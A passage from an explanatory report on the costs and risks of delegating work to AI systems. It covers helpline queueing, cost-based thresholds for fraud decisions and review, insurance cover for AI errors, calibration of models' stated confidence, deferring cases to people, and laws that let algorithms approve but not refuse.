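So far the calculation covers only staff time and money, but a system can also shorten the wait for the people it serves. Suppose one clerk answers the association's helpline. Calls last six minutes on average, so the clerk can handle 10 an hour, and 9 an hour come in. The clerk has enough time for all of them, yet callers wait 54 minutes on average, because calls arrive in clumps and a clerk who is busy 90% of the time has little time to clear a backlog.

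The standard formula for such a queue is:

average wait = b / (1 − b) × average length of a call

Here b is the share of time the clerk is busy. When b is 0.9, the first part of the formula is 9, which is the average number of callers on the line or ahead in the queue, and each takes six minutes. The formula assumes calls arrive at random, their lengths vary widely and nobody hangs up. On a real helpline, some callers would give up long before 54 minutes, which would shorten the queue but leave their repairs unreported.

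| Situation | Calls reaching the clerk per hour | Calls the clerk can handle per hour | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| No system | 9 | 10 | 54 minutes |
| System settles a tenth of calls | 8.1 | 10 | 26 minutes |
| System settles half | 4.5 | 10 | 5 minutes |
| System settles half, and the rest are harder | 4.5 | 6 | 30 minutes |

A system that settles only one call in ten cuts the wait by more than half. A clerk who worked 10% faster would shorten it about as much, so the association should consider that too. If the system settles half the calls, the wait almost disappears, provided the remaining calls are no harder than average. They probably will be harder, because a system tends to settle the simple ones. If they take ten minutes each, the clerk can handle only 6 an hour and the wait is 30 minutes. If they take twelve minutes each, the wait is 108 minutes, twice as long as before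 the association bought the system.

Cutting staff has the same effect. If the remaining calls are no harder but the association halves the clerk's hours on the line, capacity falls to 5 calls an hour, and callers who need a person wait 108 minutes. The association can't count the same spare hours as both a saving in wages and a shorter wait.

Tenants, rather than the association, bear the cost of waiting. If their time is worth $15 an hour, nine callers who each wait 54 minutes lose about $122 in total for every hour the line is open. If the system settles half the calls and the rest are harder, the loss is about $34. The difference may well be more than the clerk's hourly wage. The benefit is even larger at night, because a tenant who reports a leak at eleven would otherwise wait until morning.

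### Cheap, instant service attracts more requests

These estimates assume that people keep asking for the same amount of help, but a quick and easy service may lead them to ask for more. A tenant who used to put up with a dripping tap, or gave up after 20 minutes on hold, may now report it. If calls rise from 9 to 11 an hour and the system still settles half, 5.5 an hour reach the clerk. If these are the harder calls, the wait for the clerk rises from 30 minutes to 110. At 12 calls an hour, the clerk can't keep up, and the queue grows for as long as the line is open.

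Businesses' use of AI has grown quickly. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026) studied how business customers use the company's large reasoning models, which work through harder problems in many steps. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026) reports that weekly requests to these models rose 3.5-fold per active user between 20 April and 22 November 2026, while requests to all models rose 1.4-fold.

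This doesn't establish that low prices or short waits caused the growth, because OpenAI also released three families of models in the same months and the models improved. Better performance seems to explain only part of the growth. Across 19 kinds of department, the correlation between a model's improvement on GDPval and the growth in its share of use was 0.34, so differences in improvement account for about 12% of the variation in growth.

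Many of the extra requests may be worth having, such as a tenant's report of a leak before the ceiling comes down, but they still cost money. If the cost per case falls by 60% and the number of cases rises to two and a half times what it was, the association's total bill stays the same. A budget that multiplies the saving per case by last year's number of cases would wrongly show a 60% cut.

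## Putting a price on errors

The savings estimates treat a bad output as work that someone has to redo. Many errors cost more than that, and their cost determines how sure a system should be before it acts. Card payments are a simple first example because both kinds of error can be priced in dollars.

### How sure a bank should be before it declines a payment

Let p be the probability that a payment is fraudulent, L the loss if the bank approves a fraudulent payment, and D the cost of declining a genuine one, such as a lost fee and an annoyed customer. Approving the payment costs pL on average, and declining it costs (1 − p)D. Declining is cheaper when pL is greater than (1 − p)D, which rearranges to:

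p > D / (D + L)

If L is $100 and D is $10, the threshold is 10/110, or about 9%. The bank should therefore decline a payment with a 10% chance of being fraudulent, even though it is probably legitimate. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) credits this rule to the computer scientist Charles Elkan. The threshold is 50% only when the two errors cost the same, so software that picks the likelier answer usually applies the wrong threshold.

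The formula changes if the bank pays something for every flag. *Instance-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Learning for Detecting Transfer Fraud* (2020) puts the administrative cost of each flagged bank transfer at about €10, whether or not the transfer is fraudulent. The threshold is then €10 divided by the amount of the transfer, or 1% for a transfer of €1,000. If a €1,000 transfer has a 10% chance of being fraudulent, letting it through costs €100 on average, so it is worth spending €10 to stop it.

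Both formulas need a true probability, but many systems produce only a score that ranks cases from less to more suspicious. A bank can instead take past payments whose outcome it knows, add up the total cost of errors at each possible threshold, and choose the threshold with the lowest total cost. *Vandalism Detection in Wikipedia* (2010) found that a threshold chosen by testing cost less than the one from the formula. It also found that once wrongly flagging a good edit cost more than 30 times as much as missing a bad one, the lowest-cost threshold was so high that the software no longer separated good edits from bad.

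### The same software can pay or lose money as fraud rates change

When 0.1% of payments are fraudulent, software that catches 90% of the fraud and wrongly flags 1% of the honest payments raises 10,890 flags per million payments. About 8% of the flagged payments are fraudulent, which is below the 9% threshold. Declining every flagged payment saves $90,000 in fraud and costs $99,900 in wrongly declined payments, so the bank would be $9,900 better off without the software.

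| Share of payments that are fraudulent | Frauds caught | Honest payments flagged | Share of flags that are fraud | Net effect of declining every flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,000 | 9,900 | 48% | $801,000 gained |
| 0.1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8% | $9,900 lost |
| 0.01% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% | $90,990 lost |

The software is equally good at telling fraudulent payments from honest ones in every row. So a supplier that demonstrates it on a sample where 1 payment in 100 is fraudulent can promise a large gain to a bank that will lose money by using it.

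The bank can keep the software and raise the threshold. If a higher setting catches only 70% of the fraud but wrongly flags just 0.2% of the honest payments, the bank gains about $50,000 in the middle row. It should repeat the calculation whenever the fraud rate changes.

### What makes a task tolerant of error

Most tasks have no price list like this one, but an organisation can still judge how much error is acceptable in a task. A task can tolerate mistakes if they are small, quickly noticed, reversible and independent of one another, and if the person they affect agreed to the risk.

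Independence is the least obvious of these. If each of 1,000 decisions has its own 1% chance of being wrong, the organisation should expect about 10 errors and will almost never see more than 20. If a single fault has a 1% chance of making all 1,000 decisions wrong, the average is still 10, but the organisation will see either no errors or 1,000. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) gives the example of a badly adjusted vision system on a production line, which can pass an entire defective run before anyone notices, leading to thousands of identical claims instead of one.

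The housing association could apply the five conditions to three tasks it might delegate.

| | Labelling photographs in its archive | Sorting repair messages | Deciding which tenants to take to court over unpaid rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of a mistake | A search misses a picture | $100 for a wasted visit, thousands for a missed emergency | A family may lose its home |
| Noticed | Late or never | Often within hours, if water is coming in | Perhaps only at the hearing |
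| Can be undone | Yes, by changing the label | Partly | Hardly, once the family has moved out |
| Independent | No | Not if the system misreads broken English | Not if it misreads late benefit payments as arrears |
| Borne by | The association | Mostly the tenant | The tenant |

The archive fails two of the conditions, but a system that mislabeled every picture of a boiler for a year would do almost no harm, so the association can let it run without checks. The court decisions fail all five, and a high accuracy score would not change that. A system might still help by gathering a tenant's payment records for an officer who makes the decision.

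Sorting repair requests lies in between, and the association can make it more tolerant of errors. If the system replies to each routine request with the expected date of the visit and a number to ring if things get worse, a tenant whose emergency was misread as routine finds out in minutes. The system makes as many mistakes as before, but fewer of them end with a ruined ceiling. Consent is harder to arrange, because a line in the tenancy agreement means little if the tenant has no other way to report a leak.

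### When it pays to check every output

Checking is the usual way to make errors cheaper, and its own price is known. Patwardhan and colleagues put a full review of one professional task at $86, and their ratings imply that about 1.8% of GPT-5's outputs were catastrophic. Let q be that share and C the cost of one catastrophic error that nobody catches. Reviewing everything pays on that ground alone when:

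qC > $86

So C must exceed about $4,700. An insulting email to one customer probably costs less than that, and a wrong diagnosis costs far more.

The calculation assumes that the reviewer catches every catastrophic output. If the reviewer catches only half of them, the break-even point doubles to about $9,400. The calculation also ignores lesser errors. About another 16% of outputs were bad but not catastrophic. If each of those would cost $200 once released, catching them saves about $32 per task, and the break-even point for catastrophic errors falls to about $3,000. Finally, the calculation leaves out the cost of redoing the work, which is fair only if the organisation would have had to redo a catastrophic job anyway.

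Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their savings estimates leave out catastrophic mistakes. This matters most for an organisation that skips the review. GPT-5's unreviewed work costs 76 cents a task, compared with $361 for a professional's, but the saving disappears if catastrophic errors cost more than about $20,000 each. The comparison is slightly biased against the model, because professionals also make catastrophic mistakes and the study did not count them.

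### Rare and very large losses

A 1.8% error rate shows up in any reasonable test, but much rarer errors usually don't. Suppose a system that answers tenants' questions gives dangerous advice about a gas boiler once in 100,000 replies, and each time this leads to a claim of $5 million. The average cost is $50 per reply, probably far more than the system saves. But a trial of 2,000 replies has a 98% chance of containing no dangerous advice, in which case the association would record the cost of such errors as zero.

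A trial with no errors proves little about rare ones. A statistical rule of thumb is that if a given kind of error never appears in n cases, the association can be 95% confident only that its true rate is below about 3/n. For 2,000 replies that is 1 in 667, and errors at that rate would cost $7,500 a reply. Running more ordinary messages through the system is a slow way to learn more. The association would do better to list the ways in which one reply could badly hurt someone, write a few hundred messages likely to prompt such replies, and check the system's answers.

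Even a correct average can be the wrong number to use when a single error could cost more than the organization has. A 1% chance each year of losing $5 million averages $50,000 a year, which a large insurer could treat as a running cost. The same loss would bankrupt an association with $2 million in reserves, and the people it had harmed would be left $3 million short.

### Errors that somebody else pays for

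An organisation that bears only part of the cost of its errors will tolerate too many of them. The bank's $10 for a wrongly declined payment covers its own cost but not that of the customer, who may be stuck at a petrol station with an empty tank. If the customer's trouble is worth $40, the full cost is $50 and the right threshold is 50/150, or 33%. Because the bank counts only its own $10, it sets the threshold at 9% and wrongly declines too many payments.

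The threshold can also be too high. If the law let the bank pass all fraud losses on to customers, L would be zero for the bank, the threshold would be 100%, and the bank would have no financial reason to decline anything.

The same problem affects reviews. Suppose a catastrophic error costs the organisation $3,000 and a patient $7,000. An $86 review prevents about $183 of this combined harm on average, so it is worth doing. But it saves the organisation only $55, so a manager who looks at the accounts will drop it.

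*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) predicts that this will get worse. In its model, the cost of having AI do a task falls quickly, while the cost of having a person verify the result stays high because people's time is limited. Firms then find it profitable to release unchecked work, keeping the gain while the risk spreads to everyone else. The argument is theoretical, and the forecasts of how far this will go are much less certain than the incentive itself, which follows from the arithmetic above alone. The paper recommends liability rules that make firms pay for rare, very large losses.

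### Sending the bill back through the courts

The law already puts a price on some AI errors. Rosanes's *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* describes how a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misled, ruling that the airline was responsible for information on its website. An airline that expects to pay for misleading answers has a reason to track how often its chatbot gives them.

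For liability to work, the injured person has to know about the error, be able to prove it, and think the claim is worth the trouble. Someone who loses $30 to a wrong answer rarely sues, and a tenant whose repair waited three weeks may never learn that software put the request in the wrong queue. Liability therefore works best for large, obvious harms and poorly for small errors that affect thousands of people, which cheap systems can easily produce.

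It can also be unclear who should pay for an error. Rosanes reports that a business may blame the developer of an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, while the developer replies that the business set the agent up badly or gave it too much access. An organisation can settle some of this in advance in its contract with the supplier.

### Whether insurers will cover the errors

Insurance turns a rare loss into a yearly bill. The association with a 1% chance of losing $5 million would pay somewhat more than $50,000, which would appear in its budget even in years when nothing happened. If the insurer charged less to customers who tested their systems and reviewed risky outputs, the association would have a reason to do both. Charging everybody the same premium would remove that reason.

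Until recently, most insurers did not charge specifically for AI, because their policies did not mention it. The industry calls this "silent" cover. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which certifies and insures AI agents, estimates that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to such agents may lie in policies written without them in mind. This estimate should be treated with some caution because AIUC gains if firms buy special AI cover, but people who don't sell AI policies describe the same gap. Evan Greenberg, who runs the insurer Chubb, called AI liability "not contemplated in casualty underwriting to date" (Hemenway, 2026, *Chubb CEO Greenberg*).

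In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover, the policy that pays when a business injures someone or damages property. Lyons explains that the broadest clause excludes harm "arising out of" any system that is trained on data and can create content or responses. The narrowest, set out in the Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), applies only to "personal and advertising injury", which includes libel. The insurer W. R. Berkley has gone further, with an exclusion, for policies covering professional mistakes and directors' decisions, that applies to almost any use of AI.

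By the summer, nobody knew how many insurers had adopted the standard clauses. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) quotes the lawyer Alana McMullin, who expects them to spread fast but sees why some insurers will hold back, because a policy that excludes AI is unattractive to customers who use AI everywhere. John Doyle, head of the insurance broker Marsh, warned in October that broad exclusions would create "real confusion and uncertainty", as Saini (2026) reports in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*. Doyle also spoke of "very limited claim activity to date", which leaves insurers with little to base a price on.

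Other insurers now sell cover for the same errors. Cowbell's policy for American businesses, available from 1 January 2027, covers incidents in which an AI tool produces inaccurate or unsafe output, acts without a required approval or exceeds its authority. According to Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026), the policy may cover the cost of correcting the output, notifying the people who received it, replacing money an agent sent to the wrong place and defending the resulting claims. The reinsurer Munich Re has offered a narrower product since 2018, which backs a supplier's guarantee that its model will perform as promised.

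*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 26 insurance products and exclusions with 55 ways AI can cause a loss. Where an insurer's position was visible, the insurer claimed to cover the loss in 53% of cases, was silent in 28% and excluded it in 20%. Losses from false statements by AI models were among the best covered. The figures come mainly from insurers' public statements, and Leung and colleagues treat the 53% as an upper limit because the contracts may cover less.

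Customers seem willing to pay for AI insurance. The Geneva Association (2025), an insurance research body, surveyed 600 corporate insurance buyers in six countries and found that over 90% were interested in cover for generative AI and two thirds would pay at least 10% more for it. Interest tended to be higher among firms that had already had a serious incident. If those firms are also the most likely to have another, an insurer that charges an average price will attract the riskiest customers and lose money.

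Some losses may remain impossible to insure at a reasonable price. Insurers rely on claims being independent and limited in size, but the failure of one widely used model could lead to claims from thousands of customers at once. Leung and colleagues found no product that covers this build-up of losses across firms. AIUC's report *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests covering the most extreme risks with catastrophe bonds, government backing or funds shared by AI developers.

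For now, an organisation should check whether its existing insurance policies exclude AI before it estimates the cost of errors. If they do, a mistake that would be insured if a clerk made it can be uninsured if an AI system makes it. The organisation should count that uninsured loss when it compares the system with the clerk, even if the system makes fewer mistakes.

### Whether people demand too much of machines

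A manager who has done all this may still meet the objection that no machine should make such mistakes. Some evidence suggests that people forgive machines less readily than they forgive other people. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported experiments in 2015 in which people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts became less willing to rely on it, even when they had seen it beat a human forecaster. But Logg, Minson and Moore found in 2019 that people often gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm, so this reluctance is not a general dislike of algorithms.

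Holding an AI system to a stricter standard than people is a bias when it leaves the people affected worse off. In the association's test, errors cost $12,800 per 1,000 messages when the staff handled them and $9,900 when System A did. If that result holds up on a larger sample, rejecting System A because it once sent a burst pipe to the routine queue would put more tenants with burst pipes in that queue, because the staff make the same mistake more often, though less memorably.

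Scale is a better reason for strictness, and the association can estimate its effect in dollars. At 20,000 messages a year, System A would reduce the cost of errors by $58,000. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that a faulty update makes it mark every emergency as routine for a week. About four emergencies arrive in a week, so the fault would cost around $20,000, or $400 a year on average. That is too small compared with the $58,000 saving to justify rejecting the system. But if one of those four messages is about gas, $5,000 is far too low a price for missing it, and the association may reasonably insist that any message mentioning gas goes to a person.

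Unclear responsibility also justifies holding an AI system to a stricter standard. When a human dispatcher makes a mistake, the tenant can complain and a manager can ask the dispatcher what happened. If the association and the AI's supplier would each blame the other for a mistake, the tenant bears a new risk, and it is sensible to require fewer errors in return. The association can reduce that risk, which a better accuracy score would not address, by accepting liability in writing and naming the person who answers complaints.

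## Choosing which cases the system finishes and which go to a person

The card software described so far could only approve or decline a payment. A bank can also let the software abstain and pass the payment to an investigator. This often costs less than having people review every payment or none, because the software's predictions are nearly certain for most payments and people can concentrate on the rest.

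### Chow's rule

In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), C. K. Chow worked out when a machine should pass a case on instead of answering. Under Chow's rule, the machine gives its most likely answer only if that answer is probable enough, and the required probability depends on how much an error costs compared with passing the case on. Suppose misreading a cheque costs a bank $10 and having a clerk read it costs 50 cents. The machine should then give the clerk every cheque it has more than a 5% chance of misreading.

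For a yes-or-no question, the rule sets a range of probabilities in which the machine abstains. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) explains that if abstaining is a fifth as bad as an error, the machine answers yes when the probability of yes is above 80%, answers no when it is below 20%, and abstains in between.

A system can also be unreliable when a case is unlike anything in its training data. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes these unfamiliar cases from ambiguous ones, such as a smudged digit that could be a 1 or a 7. The system's own confidence score may not reveal that a case is unfamiliar. The paper describes a separate filter that compares each new case with the training data and stops unfamiliar ones before the system answers.

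### A review band for card payments

Suppose again that an approved fraud costs the bank $100 and a wrongly declined payment costs $10. An investigator who is always right can review a payment for $2. If p is the probability of fraud, the average costs are:

- approve: 100p
- decline: 10(1 − p)
- review: 2

Approving a payment is cheapest when the chance of fraud is below 2%, declining is cheapest above 80%, and review is cheapest in between. Without an investigator, the bank would decline every payment above the 9% threshold. Declining a payment with a 30% chance of fraud would cost it $7 on average, compared with $2 for a review.

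The band narrows if the investigator is slower or makes mistakes.

| Investigator | Cost of a review | Approve below | Decline above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | $2 | 2% | 80% |
| Always right but slower | $5 | 5% | 50% |
| Misses 10% of frauds and declines 5% of genuine payments | $2 | 2.8% | 38% |
| Slower, with the same mistakes | $5 | 6.1% | 23% |

At about $9 a review, even a perfect investigator is not worth using, and the bank returns to a single threshold. An investigator's mistakes mostly lower the top of the band. If a payment has a 60% chance of fraud, declining it automatically costs $4 on average. Sending it to the investigator who makes mistakes costs $8.20, including $6 from frauds the investigator lets through.

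A backlog has the same effect as a slow investigator. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) analyze a language model that can pass questions to a queue of experts. They show that it should pass on a question only when the expected cost of its own error exceeds the cost of the review plus the cost of making later cases wait. If the delay adds $3 to the cost of a $2 review, the bank should send only payments with a 5% to 50% chance of fraud to review until the backlog clears. It would then approve a payment with a 4% chance of fraud, which it would have reviewed if there were no backlog.

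Some organisations will find that no band keeps both the errors and the reviewers' hours within their limits. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) argues that in this case the system does not qualify to run without review, and that the organisation must not relax the threshold after seeing the test errors.

### How coverage relates to error

Researchers call this approach selective prediction. The system answers some cases and abstains on the others, and coverage is the share it finishes without a person. An organisation can sort its test cases by the system's confidence score, highest first, and calculate the error rate at each level of coverage. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) calls the result a risk-coverage curve. If the scores are informative, the curve starts low and climbs to the system's overall error rate at 100% coverage.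 If they are not, the curve is roughly flat, and abstaining creates work for people without reducing the error rate on the cases the system finishes.

Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, measured such curves for a small language model, using questions that nearly all asked for a fact from a given passage. They trained an add-on that reads the model's internal state and estimates whether each answer is right, then tested it on six other collections of questions.

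| Highest error rate allowed among finished answers | Coverage on familiar questions | Coverage on the other collections |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 100% (19% wrong) | 100% (35% wrong) |
| 10% | 85.5% | 39.1% |
| 5% | 62.1% | 20.7% |
| 3% | 38.2% | 9.0% |

On the familiar questions, cutting the error rate from 19% to 10% lowers coverage by only about 15 points, but cutting it from 5% to 3% lowers coverage by 24. As on the helpline, people get the harder cases. At the 5% limit, 43% of the answers in the review queue are wrong.

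The share of cases a system can finish by itself differs greatly between tasks. In *RadAnnotate* (2026), a system that labels radiology reports finished 140 of 255 without a person. At two minutes a report, this cut manual work from 510 minutes to 230. But *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (2026) found that language models marking students' short answers could finish only about 11% to 20% of them at a 5% error limit, even in the best runs.

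### Calibration

The band for card payments works only if the software's probabilities are accurate. A system is calibrated if its scores match how often it is right, so it is right in about 90% of the cases it scores at 90%. If 4% of the payments that the bank's software scores at 1% are fraudulent, the bank approves them and loses an average of $4 on each, although a review would cost $2. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors.

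An organisation can often correct poor calibration by looking up how often the system was right on past cases with each score. In the study by Alves and Vermeersch, a similar correction reduced the add-on's average error in confidence from 22 percentage points to less than one.

The scores also have to separate right answers from wrong ones, which calibration doesn't guarantee. If 0.1% of payments are fraudulent, software that gives every payment a 0.1% chance of fraud is perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing which payments a person should check, because every payment falls on the same side of any threshold. Rescaling the scores can't fix this, because it leaves the cases in the same order.

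### Testing a language model's stated confidence

The easiest way to get a confidence score from a language model is to ask for one. The housing association could ask its model to label each test message and give the probability, from 0 to 100, that the label is right. It would then group the messages by stated confidence and compare each group's average confidence with the share of its labels that were right.

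| Stated confidence | Messages | Average stated | Actually right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% to 100% | 600 | 96% | 91% |
| 70% to 89% | 300 | 80% | 74% |
| Below 70% | 100 | 60% | 62% |

The gaps are 5, 6 and 2 points. Their average, weighted by the number of messages, is 5 points and is called the expected calibration error. If the association wants at least 95% of unreviewed labels to be right, it can't accept the top group's labels without review, even though their stated average is 96%. It should look most closely at scores near its threshold and collect enough cases there, because with 100 messages in a group and a true rate of 90%, the measured rate will often be off by several points.

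Another measure, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. An answer given with 90% confidence scores 0.01 if right and 0.81 if wrong, so the measure penalises confident errors heavily. On questions with four options, someone who guesses at random and states 25% confidence will average 0.1875.

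*ConfidenceBench* (Ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 such questions, and five scored worse than that random guesser. The best two scored 0.103, about the same as the one human volunteer. A quarter of the questions were practically unanswerable, such as one about the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day, so the test is harsher than most office work.

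In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) found that 11 models stated 88% confidence on average but were right 79% of the time. The models were overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on easy ones, as people tend to be. This pattern is awkward for delegation because hard cases most need to reach a person. Newer models have since overtaken the ones tested.

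The evidence is mixed on whether a model's stated confidence can be used to decide which answers need review. It was useless for this in the small model that Alves and Vermeersch tested, which gave only eight different scores across 10,705 answers. No threshold reached even 90% accuracy. But *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* found that, for marking, stated confidence was better calibrated than the alternatives, including checking whether repeated answers agree. The wording used to ask for the model's confidence also matters a lot, according to *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), so the association should test the exact wording it will use.

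Calibration is hard to monitor after launch because nobody checks the cases the system finishes. If the model is overconfident about some kind of message, those messages stop reaching staff, and the association never finds out about the mistakes. To avoid this, Saketos and colleagues deliberately underestimate the model's accuracy until experts have reviewed enough cases. A simpler precaution is to send staff a random sample of the messages the system was confident about.

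### Comparing the system with the person on each case

A system's uncertainty is a good reason to involve a person only if the person would do better. A method called learning to defer trains the system to make that comparison. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train one component to answer and another to decide whether to use that answer or defer to the expert. Leaving aside the cost of a review, the best rule is to defer when the expert is more likely than the system to be right.

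Let s be the chance that the system is right on a case, h the chance that the person is right, E the cost of an error and R the cost of a review. Deferring pays when:

(h − s)E > R

Suppose an error costs $100 and a review costs $5. A review is then worthwhile only if the person is at least five percentage points more likely than the system to be right. On a long, rambling message, the system has a 60% chance of being right and the dispatcher has a 62% chance, so a review prevents an average of $2 in errors. On a message about an unusual boiler, the system has a 90% chance and the dispatcher, who used to repair boilers, has a 98% chance, so a review prevents an average of $8. A rule based only on the system's confidence would send the dispatcher the rambling message instead of the boiler message, even though only the boiler message is worth reviewing.

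The association needs to know how accurate its staff are on each kind of message, and a yearly average may hide large changes during the day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists who read mammograms at a workshop. The share of healthy cases they correctly cleared fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. Mou and colleagues built a system that tracks an expert's recent results and defers to the expert less when those results get worse. It beat the standard method, but only in tests with simulated experts.

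### More attempts, and too little evidence

An organisation can also raise coverage by letting the system revise its work. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, studied an arrangement in which one model answers a question about a company's financial report and another scores the answer and gives feedback. If the score is high enough, the system releases the answer. Otherwise the first model tries again, and if no answer scores high enough within a set number of rounds, the question goes to an expert.

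The system was tested on 1,476 hard questions and released only answers that scored at least 0.90. It released 31.7% of its answers when it had one round and 62.9% when it had two. The error rate among released answers rose slightly, from 13.5% to 14.4%, but because the system released nearly twice as many answers, the number of wrong ones more than doubled, from about 63 to 134. Both error rates are far too high for most financial work. When the system required a perfect score and was allowed ten rounds, it released 18.3% of its answers, and 1.5% of those were wrong.

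Cho and Sun also give a rule for when not to automate at all. The organisation sets a limit on the error rate, such as 5%, and has experts judge a sample of answers that the system would have released. For each combination of required score and number of rounds, it calculates the probability of finding so few errors in the sample if the true error rate were exactly at the limit. It approves a combination only if that probability is very small, then uses the approved combination that automates the most cases. If it approves none, every case goes to an expert.

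For example, if the true error rate were 5%, a sample of 45 answers would contain no errors about 10% of the time. If the organisation accepts a 10% risk of approving a bad combination and tests only one combination, 45 correct answers out of 45 are just enough to approve it. Cho and Sun tested 30 combinations at once, which makes it more likely that a bad one passes by chance, so by their formula the strictest combination would need about 88 correct answers with no errors.

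On the hard questions, 800 expert judgements were too few to approve any combination at the 5% limit in any of 30 trials, even though the strictest combination's measured error rate was only 1.5%. Most of the judgements were about answers that this combination would not have released. With a 10% limit, it passed in 22 of the 30 trials. Halving the gap between the true error rate and the limit roughly quadruples the number of judgements needed. A small organisation may therefore be unable to show that a good system meets the limit. More accurate systems cost less to approve as well as to run.

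### Jobs made of many steps

A system that is very reliable on each step can still fail at long jobs. If an AI agent gets each step right 97% of the time, its chance of completing 20 steps without an error is 0.97^20, or about 54%. To raise that chance to 95%, it would need to get each step right 99.7% of the time. The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that any one of them ruins the job, so an agent that corrects its own mistakes will do better.

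Having people check every step, or keep the steps they do best, can be wasteful. *The Economic Impacts of Generative AI on the Structure of Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2025) shows why. Each time work passes between a system and a person, someone has to explain what is needed and check what comes back. If several steps in a row go to the system, a person has to explain the work only once and check only the final result. Automating a step that people do better can therefore be worthwhile, because it removes the handovers on either side.

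Suppose a report requires gathering figures, reconciling them and writing a summary, which take a person 30, 10 and 30 minutes. Instructing the system and checking its work takes 10 minutes per try, and the system succeeds 90%, 80% and 90% of the time. If we consider each step separately, the person should do the reconciling, because using the system would take 12.5 minutes on average (10 ÷ 0.8). The other two steps average 11.1 minutes each with the system, so the total is about 32 minutes.

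If the system does all three steps and the person checks only the finished report, the chance of success is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 65%. At 10 minutes per check, the person spends an average of about 15 minutes to get a correct report, less than half as long. The advantage disappears if checking the finished report takes more than about 21 minutes, as it might if an error in the figures is hard to see in the summary. The person must also be able to throw away a failed attempt, so a check at the end is too late if one of the steps sends a payment or deletes a file.

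Demirer and colleagues found some support for their model in data on how people use AI. The tasks that AI performs within an occupation tend to come next to each other, and people use AI less in occupations where the tasks suited to it are scattered. However, a language model supplied the order of the tasks, so the evidence depends on how accurate that order is.

An agent can also pause only at the steps where it is unsure. In *REFLEX with Jev for Efficient Selective Control in LLM Agents* (2026), an agent with a confidence threshold of 0.5 made 69% of its decisions without help, and 250 of those 251 decisions were valid. Raising the threshold to 0.95 cut the share to 44%, which caused many more interruptions when there was only one invalid decision to prevent.

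### Letting the system approve but not refuse

Some organisations let a system approve cases but require a person to make every refusal. Canada's immigration department, IRCC, does this with visitors' applications to extend their stay. According to IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications*, a tool approves eligibility in the most routine cases and sends the rest to officers, who approve most of those too. The tool never refuses an application or recommends refusal. Even when the tool approves eligibility, an officer does the security checks and makes the final decision to grant.

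Many American states now have a similar rule for health insurers. RISE Health's *AI health insurance laws* (2026) counts seven states that passed laws in 2026 barring algorithms from making the final decision on a denial, bringing the total to more than a dozen. Becker's Payer Issues' *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* reports that in Washington, only a licensed physician or health professional may deny a request as not medically necessary. The idea is older than the current concern about AI. A 2017 Arkansas law, described in the *State AI Health Tracker*, lets any "qualified person" approve a treatment but allows only a physician to refuse one.

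One-sided delegation removes the review band's upper threshold, so the system never declines anything by itself. This would waste money on card payments, because declining a payment with a 95% chance of fraud costs 50 cents on average, while reviewing it costs $2. But if a wrongful refusal costs the applicant $1,000, automatic refusal is cheaper than a $2 review only when the probability that the refusal is correct is above 99.8%. Few systems can be shown to be that accurate, so it makes sense to require a person to review refusals.

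One-sided delegation protects people when a wrongful refusal does much more harm than a wrongful approval, but it doesn't guard against harmful approvals. A system that may approve foster carers or gun licences, but not refuse them, leaves the less dangerous decision to a person. The rule also saves little work if the outcome the system may choose is rare. Suppose the housing association let System A mark messages as emergencies but required a person to mark them as routine. System A flagged 58 of the 1,000 test messages, so staff would still have to read the other 942.

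Applicants with unusual circumstances can also lose out before anyone refuses them, because they wait for an officer while routine applicants get a quick answer. Meurrens on Immigration's *Artificial Intelligence and Canadian Immigration* points out that an officer who knows an application's risk tier might be swayed by it. New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa* reports on a study that describes automated sorting as shaping outcomes long before an officer signs a refusal. The department could measure how much the tier sways officers by hiding it from them on a random half of the applications and comparing the refusal rates.

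## Keeping human checks effective

Sending a case to a person prevents an error only if the person notices it. People who review a system that is usually correct tend to miss errors they have the skill to catch. For example, a housing officer who knows the correct repair deadline may still approve a draft that gives a tenant the wrong one.

### Why reviewers miss errors

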